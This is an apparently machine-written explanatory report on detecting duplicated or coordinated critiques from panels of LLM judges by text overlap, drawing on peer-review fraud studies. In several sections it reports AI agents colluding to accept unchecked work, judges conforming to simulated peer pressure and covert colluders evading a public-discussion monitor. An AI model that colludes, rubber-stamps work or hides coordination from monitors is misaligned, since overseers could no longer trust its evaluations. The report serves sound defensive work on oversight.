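# Detecting copied or coordinated critiques from LLM judges by text overlap

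## Why duplicate critiques matter and what can cause them

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares pieces of work, usually the outputs of another AI system. It normally writes a short explanation, called a critique, along with its grade. Evaluators often give the same piece of work, called an item, to a panel of several judges and combine their verdicts. Occasionally two critiques from a panel are identical or nearly so. Software can find these duplicates by comparing the texts, but interpreting them is harder because models with similar training and the same instructions can write alike without any copying.

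In an invented example, a user asks an AI assistant what 1,000 euros will grow to in ten years at 5 percent interest with monthly compounding. The assistant compounds yearly, so its answer is about 18 euros too low. Judge A writes that the answer "uses the correct formula but compounds annually instead of monthly, so the final amount is slightly too low", and gives it 2 out of 5. Judge B writes the same sentence with "total" in place of "amount". Judge C briefly praises the layout, then repeats Judge A's sentence in full. Both also give the answer a 2. The operator has to decide whether to count these critiques as three opinions or one.

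### What a second opinion is worth

Evaluators turned to LLM judges because older automatic scores compared an output with a human reference word by word and missed its meaning. But single judges also had faults, such as favouring their own outputs. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Verga and colleagues to pool the votes of several smaller models from different families. This panel agreed with human judgements more closely than one large judge did, at a seventh of the cost.

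Judges and panels also belong to scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help supervise work that people cannot fully check. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use the narrower term "AI oversight" for language models that evaluate other models or label their training data. The practice is already common. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out that LLM judges grade benchmarks, filter training text, supply reward signals and monitor deployed systems. A mistake that a whole panel shares can therefore end up in the next model's training.

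Using a second judge assumes that its verdict adds information to the first. Suppose a judge rejects 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. One rejection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by four. If a second judge of the same quality makes independent errors, its rejection multiplies the odds by four again, for a combined factor of sixteen. But if the second judge copies the first, it will repeat the rejection whether the answer is right or wrong, so the combined factor stays at four.

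Gorbett and colleagues give the matching calculation for mistakes, using one judge that wrongly accepts 10 percent of false claims and another that wrongly accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time. If the weaker judge makes every error the better one makes, the figure is 5 percent, and the weaker judge catches nothing that the better one missed. Agreement looks the same in both cases. Real panels fall somewhere between these two cases and are not always close to independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

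A critique is also useful for the problems it points out, apart from its vote. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) counted the problems that a paper's third review raised and the other two did not at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The number fell from 6.12 for the 2026 conference to 5.46 for 2027, although each review raised about as many problems as before.

Readers may count duplicate critiques as confirmation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four LLM judges false claims about invented people, backed either by one news report or by three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6 percent of the false claims with one report and 71 percent with three copies. Phi4, a somewhat larger model, accepted 21 and 90 percent. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama 3.2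 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent, so much of the effect came from the variety of names. Stronger models did not all behave this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to endorse every false claim once a note explained that the copies had one source. The experiment used news reports rather than critiques, but a model that merges a panel's critiques into a final verdict is in much the same position, except that it sees the names of judges instead of outlets.

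### Six explanations for one paragraph

The most mundane explanation for the savings example is that the system stored or delivered one output twice. A program might save a reply, fail to receive confirmation and save it again under the next judge's name, or a cache might answer Judge B's request with the text it stored for Judge A's. In either case, the texts would match exactly, except perhaps for stray spaces. The judges would not be at fault, but the panel would have one fewer vote than it seemed to have. Judge A's and Judge B's critiques differ by a word, which counts against this explanation.

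Two judge names may also refer to the same model. An operator might reach it through two providers, or list it under both a dated version name and a name that always points to the newest release. The critiques may still differ, because a model usually picks its words with some randomness and two runs can diverge early. With the randomness turned down, they may share whole sentences. This is usually no worse than a careless configuration, unless a provider has swapped one model for another without disclosing it. The operator has a second run of the same judge, and can learn more from it about the judge's consistency than about the answer.

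A common rubric or template produces scattered matches between critiques. If a template requires every judge to begin with "Correctness:" and to name "the most serious error", those words will recur across critiques, while the text around them can differ. Such boilerplate is innocent, but it causes many false alarms. Metales and colleagues labelled 150 pairs of news articles that their copy detector had flagged. In 27 of the pairs the stories were different, and all 27 had matched on text such as login pages and report templates. A rubric can also make verdicts more alike. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a panel of five judges and found that clarifying the rubric increased their agreement with one another but not with people.

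Two models can also make the same criticism because of a shared prior, a tendency from common training to say the same thing before either sees the other's output. The compounding error is the only thing wrong with the assistant's answer, and there are few natural ways to say so, so the wording may match, but the same criticism may just as well appear in different words. Again, nobody is at fault. This explanation is plausible, given that AI reviewers of one paper make the same criticism roughly six times as often as human reviewers do, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Agreement that comes from a shared prior is no reason to trust the verdict, however. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, reports that three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the human annotators agreed among themselves,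 and attributes this to a pattern the models share, not to a closer match with human judgement.

One judge may have read another's critique before writing its own, because the two share a conversation history or a folder, or because the operator planned a round of discussion. The second judge may copy the text verbatim, edit it lightly, reword it completely, or adopt only the verdict. It is at fault if it looked up the other critique when it was supposed to grade alone, but not if it read the critique as part of a planned discussion.

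Seeing other judges' verdicts can be enough to make a majority vote unreliable. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six open models whether items were safe, then asked again after a message in which six simulated peers all gave the wrong label. On average, the models wrongly flagged harmless items 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent when the peers abstained. The false alarm rate of the six models' majority vote rose from 43 to 100 percent. The simulated peers gave no reasons for their labels, so the experiment does not show how much text a judge would copy from a real critique.

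Deliberate copying also has a precedent on Bittensor, a network where participants called validators score the work of others. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators who skip the evaluation and submit scores derived from the public table of other validators' scores. Validators there submit only numerical scores, without written critiques. The proposed remedy is to make each validator lock in its scores before any become visible, and *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same for people and organisations that evaluate language models.

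Finally, the judges may have coordinated on a verdict, by exchanging messages or by following the same hidden instruction to favour one company's model. Their texts need not match, and anyone who wanted to hide the coordination would make sure they differed. Somebody is usually at fault, even if only the person who wrote the instruction, but coordination can also develop without any instruction.

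### Copying is not collusion

Strictly, copying means that one judge's text derives from another's. Collusion means that judges coordinate their verdicts instead of judging separately, whether or not they share text. If Judge C had copied Judge A's sentence and then given the answer a 4, that would be copying without collusion.

Collusion without copying is the more troublesome case for text-overlap detection. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied two AI agents that each solve a task and then accept or reject the other's work, over ten episodes. An agent may accept only after reading its partner's complete work log, but the log runs to thousands of characters and the messages can carry only about one thousand, so the agents should always reject. However, the partner's work is usually correct, and an agent that rejects it is then told that its verdict was wrong. The agents followed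 the rule in the first episode, but across all ten, both accepted work without reading the full log in 65.0 percent of episodes. Training that rewarded verdicts for the evidence behind them reduced this to 1.0 percent.

Nobody had told these agents to collude, and neither had to copy the other's text. Collusion can also continue after the reward for it ends. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) told colluding pairs that the reward had stopped, but they still accepted each other's unchecked work in 56, 100 and 97 percent of episodes, depending on the model. The lack of a current motive therefore doesn't rule out collusion. Both experiments involve partners who check each other, whereas a panel grades a third party's answer, and the tendency toward mutual approval may well be weaker in a panel.

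Metales and colleagues make a similar distinction for news, using "collusion" only for outlets that agree on a false claim without copying one another. They also distinguish whether two texts are similar, whether one derives from the other, whether the sources gathered their information separately, and whether the claim is true. A text comparison measures only similarity. Inferring any of the others takes further argument, which in the savings example could support several conclusions.

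### One item or two

Two critiques form a same-item pair if they assess the same item and a cross-item pair if they don't. Searches of referee reports mostly look for the same text used on different manuscripts. *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* (2022), for instance, compared each referee's comments with those of every other referee. There is little reason for two reports on unrelated manuscripts to share a specific paragraph, so a long match is odd in itself.

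Three judges who each grade 100 items write 300 critiques, which form 44,550 cross-item pairs but only 300 same-item pairs, three for each item. The same-item pairs matter most when the operator adds up the votes on an answer. But same-item critiques share a subject, so they name the same formula, quote the same line and describe the same mistake.

Gusev measured the size of this effect in peer reviews, using a language model to list the problems each review raised and match them. Two reviews of the same paper shared 11.1 percent of the problems on the shorter list, while reviews of different papers shared 0.4 percent. The same procedure with three other models gave 10.9 to 14.8 percent within a paper and at most 1.0 percent across papers. These figures measure overlap in what the reviewers criticised, not in their wording, where the gap could be larger or smaller. But wording almost certainly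 also overlaps more within a paper than across papers, so a level of overlap that would be alarming between critiques of different items may be ordinary between critiques of the same item.

A match between critiques of different items can therefore narrow down the cause more than an equally long match between critiques of the same item. If Judge B's complaint about annual compounding also appeared under an answer on the causes of the First World War, the answer's subject could not explain the match, but a storage error could, as could a judge that recycles text without reading. The three near-identical critiques of the savings answer are not odd in this way, because that answer does compound annually.

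### What direct tests exist

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have used shingling to detect collusion in a panel's critiques. Shingling cuts each text into short overlapping runs of words or characters and counts the runs that two texts share. Nobody knows how often the method would catch a colluding panel, or how often it would flag an honest one. Any estimate has to be inferred from related work on referee reports, news copy, AI-written reviews and colluding agents.

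*Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced judgment detection, the task of telling whether a human or a language model produced a set of grades. The task is less relevant to copied critiques than its name suggests, because it uses the grades and the graded material without any critique text, and it does not test whether one judge copied another.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports the nearest direct test of detecting collusion from what a group writes in public. Committees of three to eight AI agents discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote, and in some runs a hidden subset has private orders to push the worse option. In 57 percent of these collusion attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build from public positions caught 5 percent of attempts when allowed one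 false alarm per hundred honest discussions. This result is discouraging, but it does not transfer directly to copied critiques, because the detector tracked which option each agent supported rather than similarities in wording, and committee members hear one another speak, while judges who grade separately do not.

One of their transcripts does contain a textual trace. A colluder's public message calls the favoured option "both technically and operationally prudent", a phrase her partner had suggested in private. A text comparison would have easily found the match, but only with access to the private channel, which the monitor did not have.

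## What searches of referee reports for copied text have found

Academic journals have faced a similar problem for longer. An editor sends a manuscript to two or three referees, who should assess it separately, and then weighs their reports together. If one referee copies somebody else's report, or one person reviews under two names, the editor has fewer opinions than reports. Publishers keep these reports, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, and several teams have searched the archives for copied text. People wrote most of the reports, so the percentages they found don't apply directly to LLM judges. But the archives are still the best place to see what text matching finds and how much work it takes to explain a match.

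### Six searches of one publisher's archive

The most detailed study began when an editor at SAGE Publishing noticed that two referees had left identical comments in two different reviews. Adam Day, a data scientist there, describes this in Retraction Watch's *How to find evidence of paper mills using peer review comments*. He looked through a long list of plagiarism checkers, found none that quite suited the job, and built some simple searches instead. He published the results in 2022 as *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud*.

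Day started with comments from 23 journals and dropped four of the journals because their forms included questions that referees often copied into their comments. He also dropped comments that were shorter than 150 characters, came from later rounds of review, or recommended rejection. That left 218,204 comments from 62,794 referee accounts on 66,815 articles. He doesn't say why he dropped the rejections, but fake referees are presumably used to get papers accepted. That filter wouldn't suit a panel of LLM judges, because colluding judges could just as easily agree to mark down a competitor's answers.

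Day first searched for exact duplicates. The search ignored punctuation, digits, and comments under 20 words, and kept only matches between different accounts. It took less than a second and found 29 accounts with matching comments.

The second search compared comments sentence by sentence. Day scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, which here is the number of distinct sentences the two comments share divided by the number that appear in either. Pairs above 0.5 were very rare. His table of results lists 58 accounts for this search, but that is probably an error. A separate table shows how many accounts each search found that each of the others missed, and its figures only add up if the sentence search found 72.

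Day's third search used shingling by characters with MinHash, which finds similar texts without comparing every pair, and it found 98 accounts. In the fourth, he used a search engine to retrieve the comments most similar to each comment, scored these candidates on five similarity measures, and kept the top 0.1 percent on each. This took more than nine hours and found 204 accounts, but the results were noisier, as many of the accounts were in pairs with no link to anyone else.

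Day designed the last two searches to find referees who reuse a few sentences and write the rest from scratch. In the first, he picked out by hand some frequently repeated sentences that contained language mistakes, and searching for these led to 58 accounts. In the second, he took every sentence written by the accounts he had already caught and looked for similar sentences in everyone else's comments. This search found 297 accounts, the most of any, but it depended on the earlier ones. If they had wrongly included an innocent account, it would also have flagged other innocent accounts that wrote like it.

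The exact search found 13 accounts that the sentence search missed, even though identical comments must contain identical sentences. Day attributes this to having removed punctuation and numbers only for the exact search. He told Retraction Watch that he had meant to try several methods and keep the best one, but each found different things. For routine use, he suggests combining an index of exact duplicates with the search engine. With a few hundred critiques from a panel, speed hardly matters, and an operator can compare every pair.

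Day then drew a network linking any two accounts whose comments had ever matched. He ranked the accounts with PageRank, the formula Google's founders devised for web pages, which scores an account highly if it is linked to other well-connected accounts. Investigators can start with the highest-ranked accounts. Two referees may write the same short report by chance, but a large group of accounts that repeatedly produce the same comment almost certainly share a source.

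In total, 357 accounts had produced full or partial duplicates, and 47 of them formed one large cluster. When Day checked some of the manuscripts these 47 had reviewed, he found ones that editors had rejected on suspicion of coming from a paper mill, a business that fabricates research papers and sells the authorship. He therefore assumed that a paper mill ran all 47 accounts, which had reviewed 77 articles. He removed another 29 accounts as innocent and ran the searches again. He reports no verdict on the remaining 310.

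*Searching for Misconduct and Paper Mills in Peer Review Comments*, Day's conference abstract on the same work, gives the 357 accounts as 0.05 percent of the total, but the correct figure is about 0.57 percent. The abstract also prints the total as 62,974 accounts instead of 62,794, which barely changes the percentage.

### Larger archives

Day could search only what SAGE held, and he could not release the confidential comments. Other teams have worked from reports that journals publish alongside their articles. *Bad smells in reviewers' reports* (Hubert, Cabanac and Labbé, 2024) examined 320,380 first-round reports from MDPI, a large open-access publisher, and found that 0.8 percent were at least 90 percent similar to another report and 1.6 percent at least 75 percent similar.

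Much of this has a mundane explanation. The 0.8 percent comes to about 2,560 reports, but they form 48,628 matching pairs, so each report matches about 38 others on average. Large groups of very short reports would produce that pattern, and the archive has many such reports. In 223 cases the whole report is a single word, such as "accept" or "none". Some of these are not real reports, because the software that collected the archive failed to pick up the text on the website. One longer report consists of the same passage pasted 50 times. The team also found identical reports on the same paper, which they did not explain.

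In one case found by searching for shared runs of ten or more words, a referee's report contains long passages that also appear in two other referees' reports on a different article. It seems that either someone assembled the report from the other two or all three drew on the same source text. A similarity score for the whole text would understate this kind of reuse, because each source accounts for only part of the report.

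In *Evidence of Use of Template-Based Peer Review Reports*, the same team (Labbé, Hubert and colleagues) later extended the work to four collections totalling 148,159 reports. They found that 0.5 to 1.3 percent of reports, depending on the collection, were highly similar to another report. Between 8 and 12 percent shared a run of at least ten terms with another report, not counting stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Counting stop words raised the share to between 11 and 25 percent, because ten terms then cover a shorter passage. A match of that length is not enough to show fraud. To look for templates, the researchers read reports that had more than 100 words in common, and found generic passages that sometimes recurred under the names of different referees.

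IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, now routinely searches referee reports for copied text. *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews* (Holst, 2026) reports that the company's checker has processed about half a million reports, some from as early as 2020, since a pilot in 2024. In nearly 2,500 of them, about 0.5 percent, more than 60 percent of the content closely matched other reports. Some referees had reused a report on several manuscripts, and some reports were resubmitted under a different name.

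### Sixty percent of what?

The published thresholds look comparable at first, but each belongs to its own measure.

| Source | What it measures | Threshold | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day's preprint, exact search | Whole comment, after cleaning | Identical | 29 accounts (0.05% of accounts) |
| Day's preprint, sentence search | Shared sentences divided by sentences in either comment | Above 0.5 | "Very rare"; no share given |
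| Day's preprint, search engine | Five similarity scores | Top 0.1% of results | 204 accounts (0.3% of accounts) |
| Hubert and colleagues | "Inter-textual similarity", with no definition | 90% or more | 0.8% of reports |
| Hubert and colleagues | The same | 75% or more | 1.6% of reports |
| Labbé and colleagues | Cosine similarity without stop words | Above 0.75 | 0.5–1.3% of reports |
| Labbé and colleagues | Shared run of terms without stop words | 10 terms | 8–12% of reports |
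| Labbé and colleagues | Shared run of terms with stop words | 10 terms | 11–25% of reports |
| Holst, on IOP's checker | Content that closely matches other reports | Above 60% | About 0.5% of reports |

Suppose two referees each write ten sentences, and six are identical. Sixty percent of each report matches the other. Day's sentence measure divides the six shared sentences by the fourteen distinct sentences in the pair, which gives 0.43, below his 0.5 level. If the second referee adds twenty sentences of original comment, 60 percent of the first report still matches, but the sentence score drops to 0.18.

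Small edits also affect the measures differently. If the second referee changes one word in each of the six shared sentences, Day's sentence score falls to zero, because no sentence matches exactly. Shared ten-word runs would remain in the longer sentences. Cosine similarity would hardly change, because in its usual form it compares the relative frequencies of words in the two texts and ignores word order. For the same reason, two honest reports with the same vocabulary can get a fairly high cosine score without sharing a sentence.

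The figures in the table's last column also differ in ways the table doesn't show. Day counted accounts and ignored matches within one account, so a referee who reused a private template would not appear in his figures unless someone else used it too. IOP's figure includes referees who recycled their own reports. The size of the archive also matters, because each added report gives the existing ones another chance of a match. Labbé and colleagues list archive size among the possible reasons why their four collections differed. IOP's 60 percent would therefore mean little if applied to a panel's critiques, because it depends on the measure IOP used, the archive it searched and the kind of writer it studied.

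### Review mills

Some copied reports were found because a reader noticed an odd sentence and looked it up, rather than by searching an archive for pairs. Chemistry World describes how María de los Ángeles Oviedo-García, a professor of business management and marketing in Seville, came across a report telling the authors that they "should cite recently published articles such as" two papers by the referee. She searched for the same sentence structure and eventually collected 85 very similar reports, with similar typing errors, from 23 MDPI journals. The referees she checked had worked together before. She calls such a network a review mill. Its members write generic reports that would fit almost any manuscript, and typically use them to ask for citations to their own papers.

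Reese Richardson, who writes about scientific reproducibility, combined the two approaches. In *The world's laziest peer reviewer* (2025), he describes how a bland report on a bladder cancer paper led him to search for its stock phrases, such as "only for a matter of consistency". He then downloaded more than 250,000 review documents from six journals and searched them for the phrases and for the papers that the reports kept recommending. Together with manual searches by him and Oviedo-García, this search found 104 articles with at least one report from the apparent mill. Some of the reports were anonymous, and others carried the signatures of different colleagues.

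*Gaming the peer review system* (Oviedo-García, Aquarius and Bishop, 2026) is the most careful study of a review mill. It covers gynaecological oncology, where a worthless review can affect patients. The researchers searched the web for boilerplate from one report, such as "Methodology is accurate and conclusions are supported by the data analysis", and found 195 reports on 170 articles that shared such text. Of these reports, 186 suggested citing a paper by someone in the mill's network, and 142 articles included suggested citations. Five members of the network also had editorial roles.

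Unlike the archive searches, this study has a comparison group. The preprint of *Gaming the peer review system* compares 59 of the signed reports with a second referee's report on the same article. Boilerplate and requests for self-citation were rare in the second reports. These are equivalent to same-item pairs for LLM judges, so the shared subject cannot explain why one report had the stock sentences and the other didn't. The comparison doesn't give an error rate, because the researchers collected the 195 reports by searching for the boilerplate. It shows that the phrases are unusual among referees of these papers, but not how often a general search for shared text would flag an honest report.

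In all three cases, the repeated text shows that the reports have a common source, and the requested citations suggest who benefits. A critique from an LLM judge normally contains no requests, so an operator who suspects collusion would have to look for the beneficiary in the verdicts, for example by checking whether the matching critiques all favour the same company's model.

### Why honest referees repeat themselves

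*Emerging plagiarism in peer-review evaluation reports* (Piniewski, Jarić and colleagues, 2024) cites a common rule of thumb that five identical words in a row probably mean plagiarism. This rule is far too strict for referee reports. Day found the nine-word sentence "Thank you for the opportunity to review this paper" so often in comments to editors that it helped persuade him to ignore short comments.

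*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) counted every phrase of 6 to 25 words in 2,000 conference reviews that people had written, some with help from AI. The most frequent phrases each appeared in about 0.5 percent of the reviews. They included "this paper addresses the problem of" and "advances in neural information processing systems", the title of a conference's proceedings, which referees presumably pasted in with their references.

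Day's preprint lists several other innocent causes. Referees copy a journal's questions into their reports as headings, name the special collection the paper was submitted to, or recommend the same reference. Some people had two accounts and used the same template in both. Editors and board members shared templates or quoted a referee's comments in their own. A few duplicates came from practice documents made for training. Day judged innocent repetition of sentences to be significantly more common than the misconduct he was looking for.

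Most of these causes have close parallels in a panel of LLM judges. For example, test runs may remain in the log. Day removed duplicate accounts and board members by hand, which worked because someone at SAGE could look up who held an account and what role they had. An operator needs equivalent records of which model produced each critique and what input it received.

Some good referees also reuse text. In *Publishing your scholarship*, Jauregui, Artino and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers whom a medical education journal had singled out for the quality of their work. Of the 44 who replied, eight repeatedly used stock phrases or paragraphs, and seven worked from a template. The sample is small and comes from one journal, but it shows that careful reviewers can reuse text. Piniewski and colleagues likewise allow for reviewers who keep a personal collection of standard criticisms, and suggest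 that some journals may offer one in their submission systems.

AI reviewers seem to repeat themselves much more than human referees do. When Baumann and colleagues had two AI reviewing agents assess the same 60 papers, one agent used its most common phrase for 13 percent of them and the other for 22 percent. The second agent's phrase was "how does the method handle", which reviewers could easily write without copying. Among AI-written reviews that people had submitted to the conference, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8 percent. Part of the gap may arise because each agent had fixed instructions, while the submitted reviews came from a variety of models and prompts. A panel of LLM judges normally works from fixed instructions too, so thresholds that suit human referees would probably raise many false alarms.

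### From a match to a decision

None of the thresholds in the table is based on a known error rate. To measure one, a publisher would need a set of reports known to be copied and another known to be independent, and would have to count the search's mistakes on each. Day set his cutoff by rarity, which determines how many pairs a search will flag but gives little indication of how many were copied. The top 0.1 percent of an archive would contain pairs even if it had no copying. He acknowledges that his totals would change significantly with different cutoffs. Hubert and colleagues and Labbé and colleagues used round numbers and give no reason for them. IOP could more easily work out an error rate because it investigates the reports that its checker flags, but Holst doesn't say how many of the nearly 2,500 cases the company confirmed.

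The usual thresholds for plagiarism are no firmer. Piniewski and colleagues ran a plagiarism checker on seven reviews of two manuscripts, and five scored between 44 and 100 percent. They note that editors usually look more closely at a submitted manuscript once its score passes 10 to 15 percent, but they warn against taking such scores at face value. They split one report that had scored 59 percent into pieces of one to three sentences and found exact matches in 22 published reports, many on unrelated subjects, which is much better evidence of copying than the score.

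The other researchers also treat a match as a reason to investigate. Day checked who had recommended the referee, because a duplicate report is more suspicious if the paper's own author suggested that referee. Some referees used the same template as the author whose paper they were reviewing. In his opinion, fewer than one in a thousand comments were suspicious. His searches flagged a much larger share of accounts, although comments and accounts are different units. He told Retraction Watch that a search like his could never be a diagnostic, because a false detection could harm an honest researcher. He would oppose automatic verdicts even if the false-detection rate were zero.

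According to *Duplicate Review Checker*, IOP Publishing's support page for the tool, research integrity staff examine each suspected duplicate. They discard the report only if they confirm the duplication, and editors then appoint new reviewers.

It helps to search for copied text early. For *Trouble at t' (review) mill* (deevybee, 2025), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop checked in July 2025 what had happened to 84 articles from the first MDPI review mill, 17 months after the publisher announced its plans for dealing with them. MDPI had taken no visible action on 46 of the articles. Another 13 had a notice of an inquiry, two had lost their published reports, and 23 had a correction, which usually meant that MDPI had deleted the offending report and the citations it had asked for. This left some articles with only one report, and MDPI requires two, so the publisher had to find new referees.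 Some of these referees wanted substantial changes to papers accepted two or three years before. A few authors agreed to make them, and others refused.

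## Turning critiques into comparable fingerprints

An operator can search a panel's critiques with much the same methods that Day and others used on referee reports. Preparing the text matters more here, because every judge on a panel works from the same rubric and template and often quotes the same answer. The operator cleans the text, removes whatever any judge would have written, cuts the rest into shingles, and counts how many shingles each pair of critiques shares. Most of the theory in this area concerns shortcuts for this counting, which very large collections need but a single panel usually doesn't.

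### Cleaning the text

Two copies of the same critique may differ in line breaks or quotation mark style, so the operator first converts every critique to a standard form, normally lower case with single spaces and no punctuation or formatting marks. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), calls the result a canonical sequence of tokens, where a token is the unit the search compares, such as a word or a letter.

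The spaces should stay. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives the example of two unrelated sentences, one about a plane ready for "touch down" and the other about a quarterback who scored a "touchdown". Deleting the spaces would give them a shared run of nine letters. Numbers should stay too, because they tie a critique to its item. Without them, a complaint that one answer is 18 euros too low would look the same as a complaint that another is 40 euros too low.

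When judges compare two answers, operators often swap the order, so one judge's "Response A" may be another's "Response B". This can hide copied text, much as renaming variables can disguise a copied program. In *Winnowing* (2003), Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken describe MOSS, a service that compares students' programming assignments. They found that they could counter renaming by replacing every variable name with the same constant and making the shingles slightly longer. Replacing both response labels with one placeholder also exposes the match, but it makes "Response A is better" identical to "Response B is better", so the operator has to compare the verdicts separately.

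The original text is also worth keeping, because an exact match between two critiques, including stray spaces, is stronger evidence of a storage fault than a match between the cleaned versions alone.

### Removing what the judges share anyway

Suppose two judges each write a 100-word critique. The same 60 words in each come from a template, and the other 40 have nothing in common. The software cuts each critique into five-word shingles (words 1 to 5, then words 2 to 6, and so on), which gives 96 shingles per critique. The template accounts for 56 of them in both critiques, so the pair has 96 + 96 − 56 = 136 different shingles. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared shingles divided by that total, which is 56/136, or about 0.41 with the template included and 0 once the operator removes it.

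The operator already has most of the text to remove. It includes the rubric, the labels that the output format requires, and the graded item, which judges often quote. Schleimer and colleagues had the same problem with code that an instructor gives every student to use. They fingerprinted the shared material as a separate document and discarded any match with it. An operator can do the same with the rubric, the prompt and the item, so that a shingle found in any of them doesn't count. This also catches quotations without quotation marks. An operator who deletes the text instead should leave a break in its place, or the software will form shingles from words that were never next to each other.

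Some boilerplate is harder to anticipate, such as a model's habitual opening sentence. The usual remedy is to look for text that recurs across the collection. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997), Broder, Glassman and colleagues ignored any shingle that occurred in more than 1,000 of their 30 million documents. Software had generated nearly all of these shingles, and they either made no difference or made unrelated pages look alike. Metales and colleagues removed every line that occurred in at least 20 of their 200,000 news articles, which raised the share of correct matches in their labelled sample from 82 to 97 percent. Neither cutoff suits a panel that has written 300 critiques, so the operator has to choose another by checking what it would remove.

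*Finding Similar Items* describes another way to reduce the influence of menus and advertisements when comparing news articles. Using only shingles made of a stop word and the next two words worked well, because stop words are much more common in ordinary prose. This should also reduce the weight of labels such as "Correctness: 2/5", but a rubric written in full sentences would still count toward the overlap.

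Stripping boilerplate can also remove evidence of copying. In the news study, seven genuine links were missed because of it. The most serious risk is that copied text is itself frequent, so if a judge pastes one paragraph under 40 answers, a rule against frequent lines will delete the paragraph the operator is looking for. Counting the judges that use a line, as well as the critiques it appears in, gives some protection, since a phrase that many unconnected models use is probably not a sign of copying. It is safer still to build the list of lines to strip from critiques by judges known to have worked separately.

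When comparing critiques of the same item, the operator can decide which lines to delete by counting how many different items each line appears under. If three judges copied a passage from one another on a single item, it appears under only that item, so this rule keeps it. A rule that counts critiques instead could delete the passage if the panel were large enough.

Removing quotations can also discard useful evidence. If two judges quote the same obscure line from an 80-line answer, their choice may be informative even though the words aren't theirs, so the operator can keep a separate record of which lines each critique quotes. Shared misquotations partly survive the removal, because the shingles that contain the mistake don't occur in the item. They deserve a close look for the same reason that Day searched for sentences with language errors.

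Stripping may also leave very little to compare. A 70-word critique that mostly restates the rubric might shrink to 12 words, or eight shingles. It helps to compute each score before and after stripping and to record how much text remained. A pair that matches only before stripping has matched on boilerplate or quotations, and the removed text will show which.

### Overlap in both directions

The savings example shows how much one changed word can lower these scores on short texts. Judge A's quoted criticism has 18 words and therefore 14 five-word shingles. Judge B's version replaces "amount" with "total", which changes the five shingles that contain that word. Although any reader would call the two texts the same sentence, they share only nine of their 19 distinct shingles, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.47.

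Suppose Judge C writes 12 words praising the layout and then repeats Judge A's 18-word critique. Judge C's critique has 26 shingles, including all 14 of Judge A's, so the Jaccard similarity is 14/26, or 0.54. If the praise were 82 words long, the similarity would fall to 14/96, or 0.15, even though Judge C had copied just as much.

Containment deals with this problem. The containment of one text in another is the share of the first text's shingles that also occur in the second. Judge A's critique has a containment of 1 in Judge C's, however much Judge C adds, while Judge C's 30-word critique has a containment of 14/26 in Judge A's. The software should compute both directions for every pair, because the operator doesn't know in advance which judge might have added material. A high containment in one direction doesn't show who copied whom, because Judge A could equally have taken one sentence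 from a longer critique by Judge C.

Both measures are coarse for short critiques. A five-word critique has a single five-word shingle, so its containment in any other text is either 0 or 1. An edit also lowers Jaccard similarity more in a short text. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word critique leaves 91 shared shingles out of 101, a score of about 0.90. The same edit gives 0.80 in a critique of 50 words and 0.52 in one of 20.

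The comparison therefore needs a minimum length. Day dropped comments under 150 characters, or roughly 25 words. That seems low for critiques, because a single word can change the score so much at that length, and 50 words after stripping would be a safer minimum. Many judges write less than that. For short critiques, the operator can look for exact matches or read the pairs that share the most shingles, without putting much weight on the score.

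Shingles are much less sensitive to the order of the text as a whole. If a judge swaps the two halves of a 100-word critique, only the four shingles that cross the join change, so the score is 92/100. The usual version also ignores repetition, because it counts each distinct shingle once. Broder also describes a version that numbers the repeats, so a phrase used three times counts three times. It needs more work and would rarely matter for critiques, unless a faulty judge repeats itself at length.

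### Words or characters, and how many

A shingle can consist of characters instead of words. *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* used runs of five characters, so "the cat sat" yields "the c", "he ca", "e cat" and so on. Small changes in wording affect character shingles less than word shingles. If one judge writes "compounds" and another "compounded", every five-word shingle containing that word changes, but most of the character shingles stay the same.

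*Finding Similar Items* recommends making shingles long enough that a given shingle is unlikely to appear in a given text. As a rough guide, it treats English as if it had 20 equally common characters. That gives 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible five-character shingles, which is enough for emails. For longer documents such as research articles, the chapter suggests nine characters. *Mining Massive Datasets* (Leskovec, 2025), the slides for a Stanford course, gives eight to ten as common practice.

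This advice assumes that the texts cover different subjects. Critiques of the same savings answer will all contain words like "monthly" and "compound", each of which supplies several five-character shingles, so a high score could mean only that the judges discussed the same mistake. Word shingles match only where the judges used the same words in the same order, so they work better for comparing critiques of the same item. Character shingles are more useful across items, or for languages that don't put spaces between words.

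Shingle length affects some kinds of overlap much more than others. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of two 100-word critiques in three situations, assuming no shingle occurs twice in a critique.

| How the critiques compare | 3-word shingles | 5-word shingles | 8-word shingles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical except for one word in the middle | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
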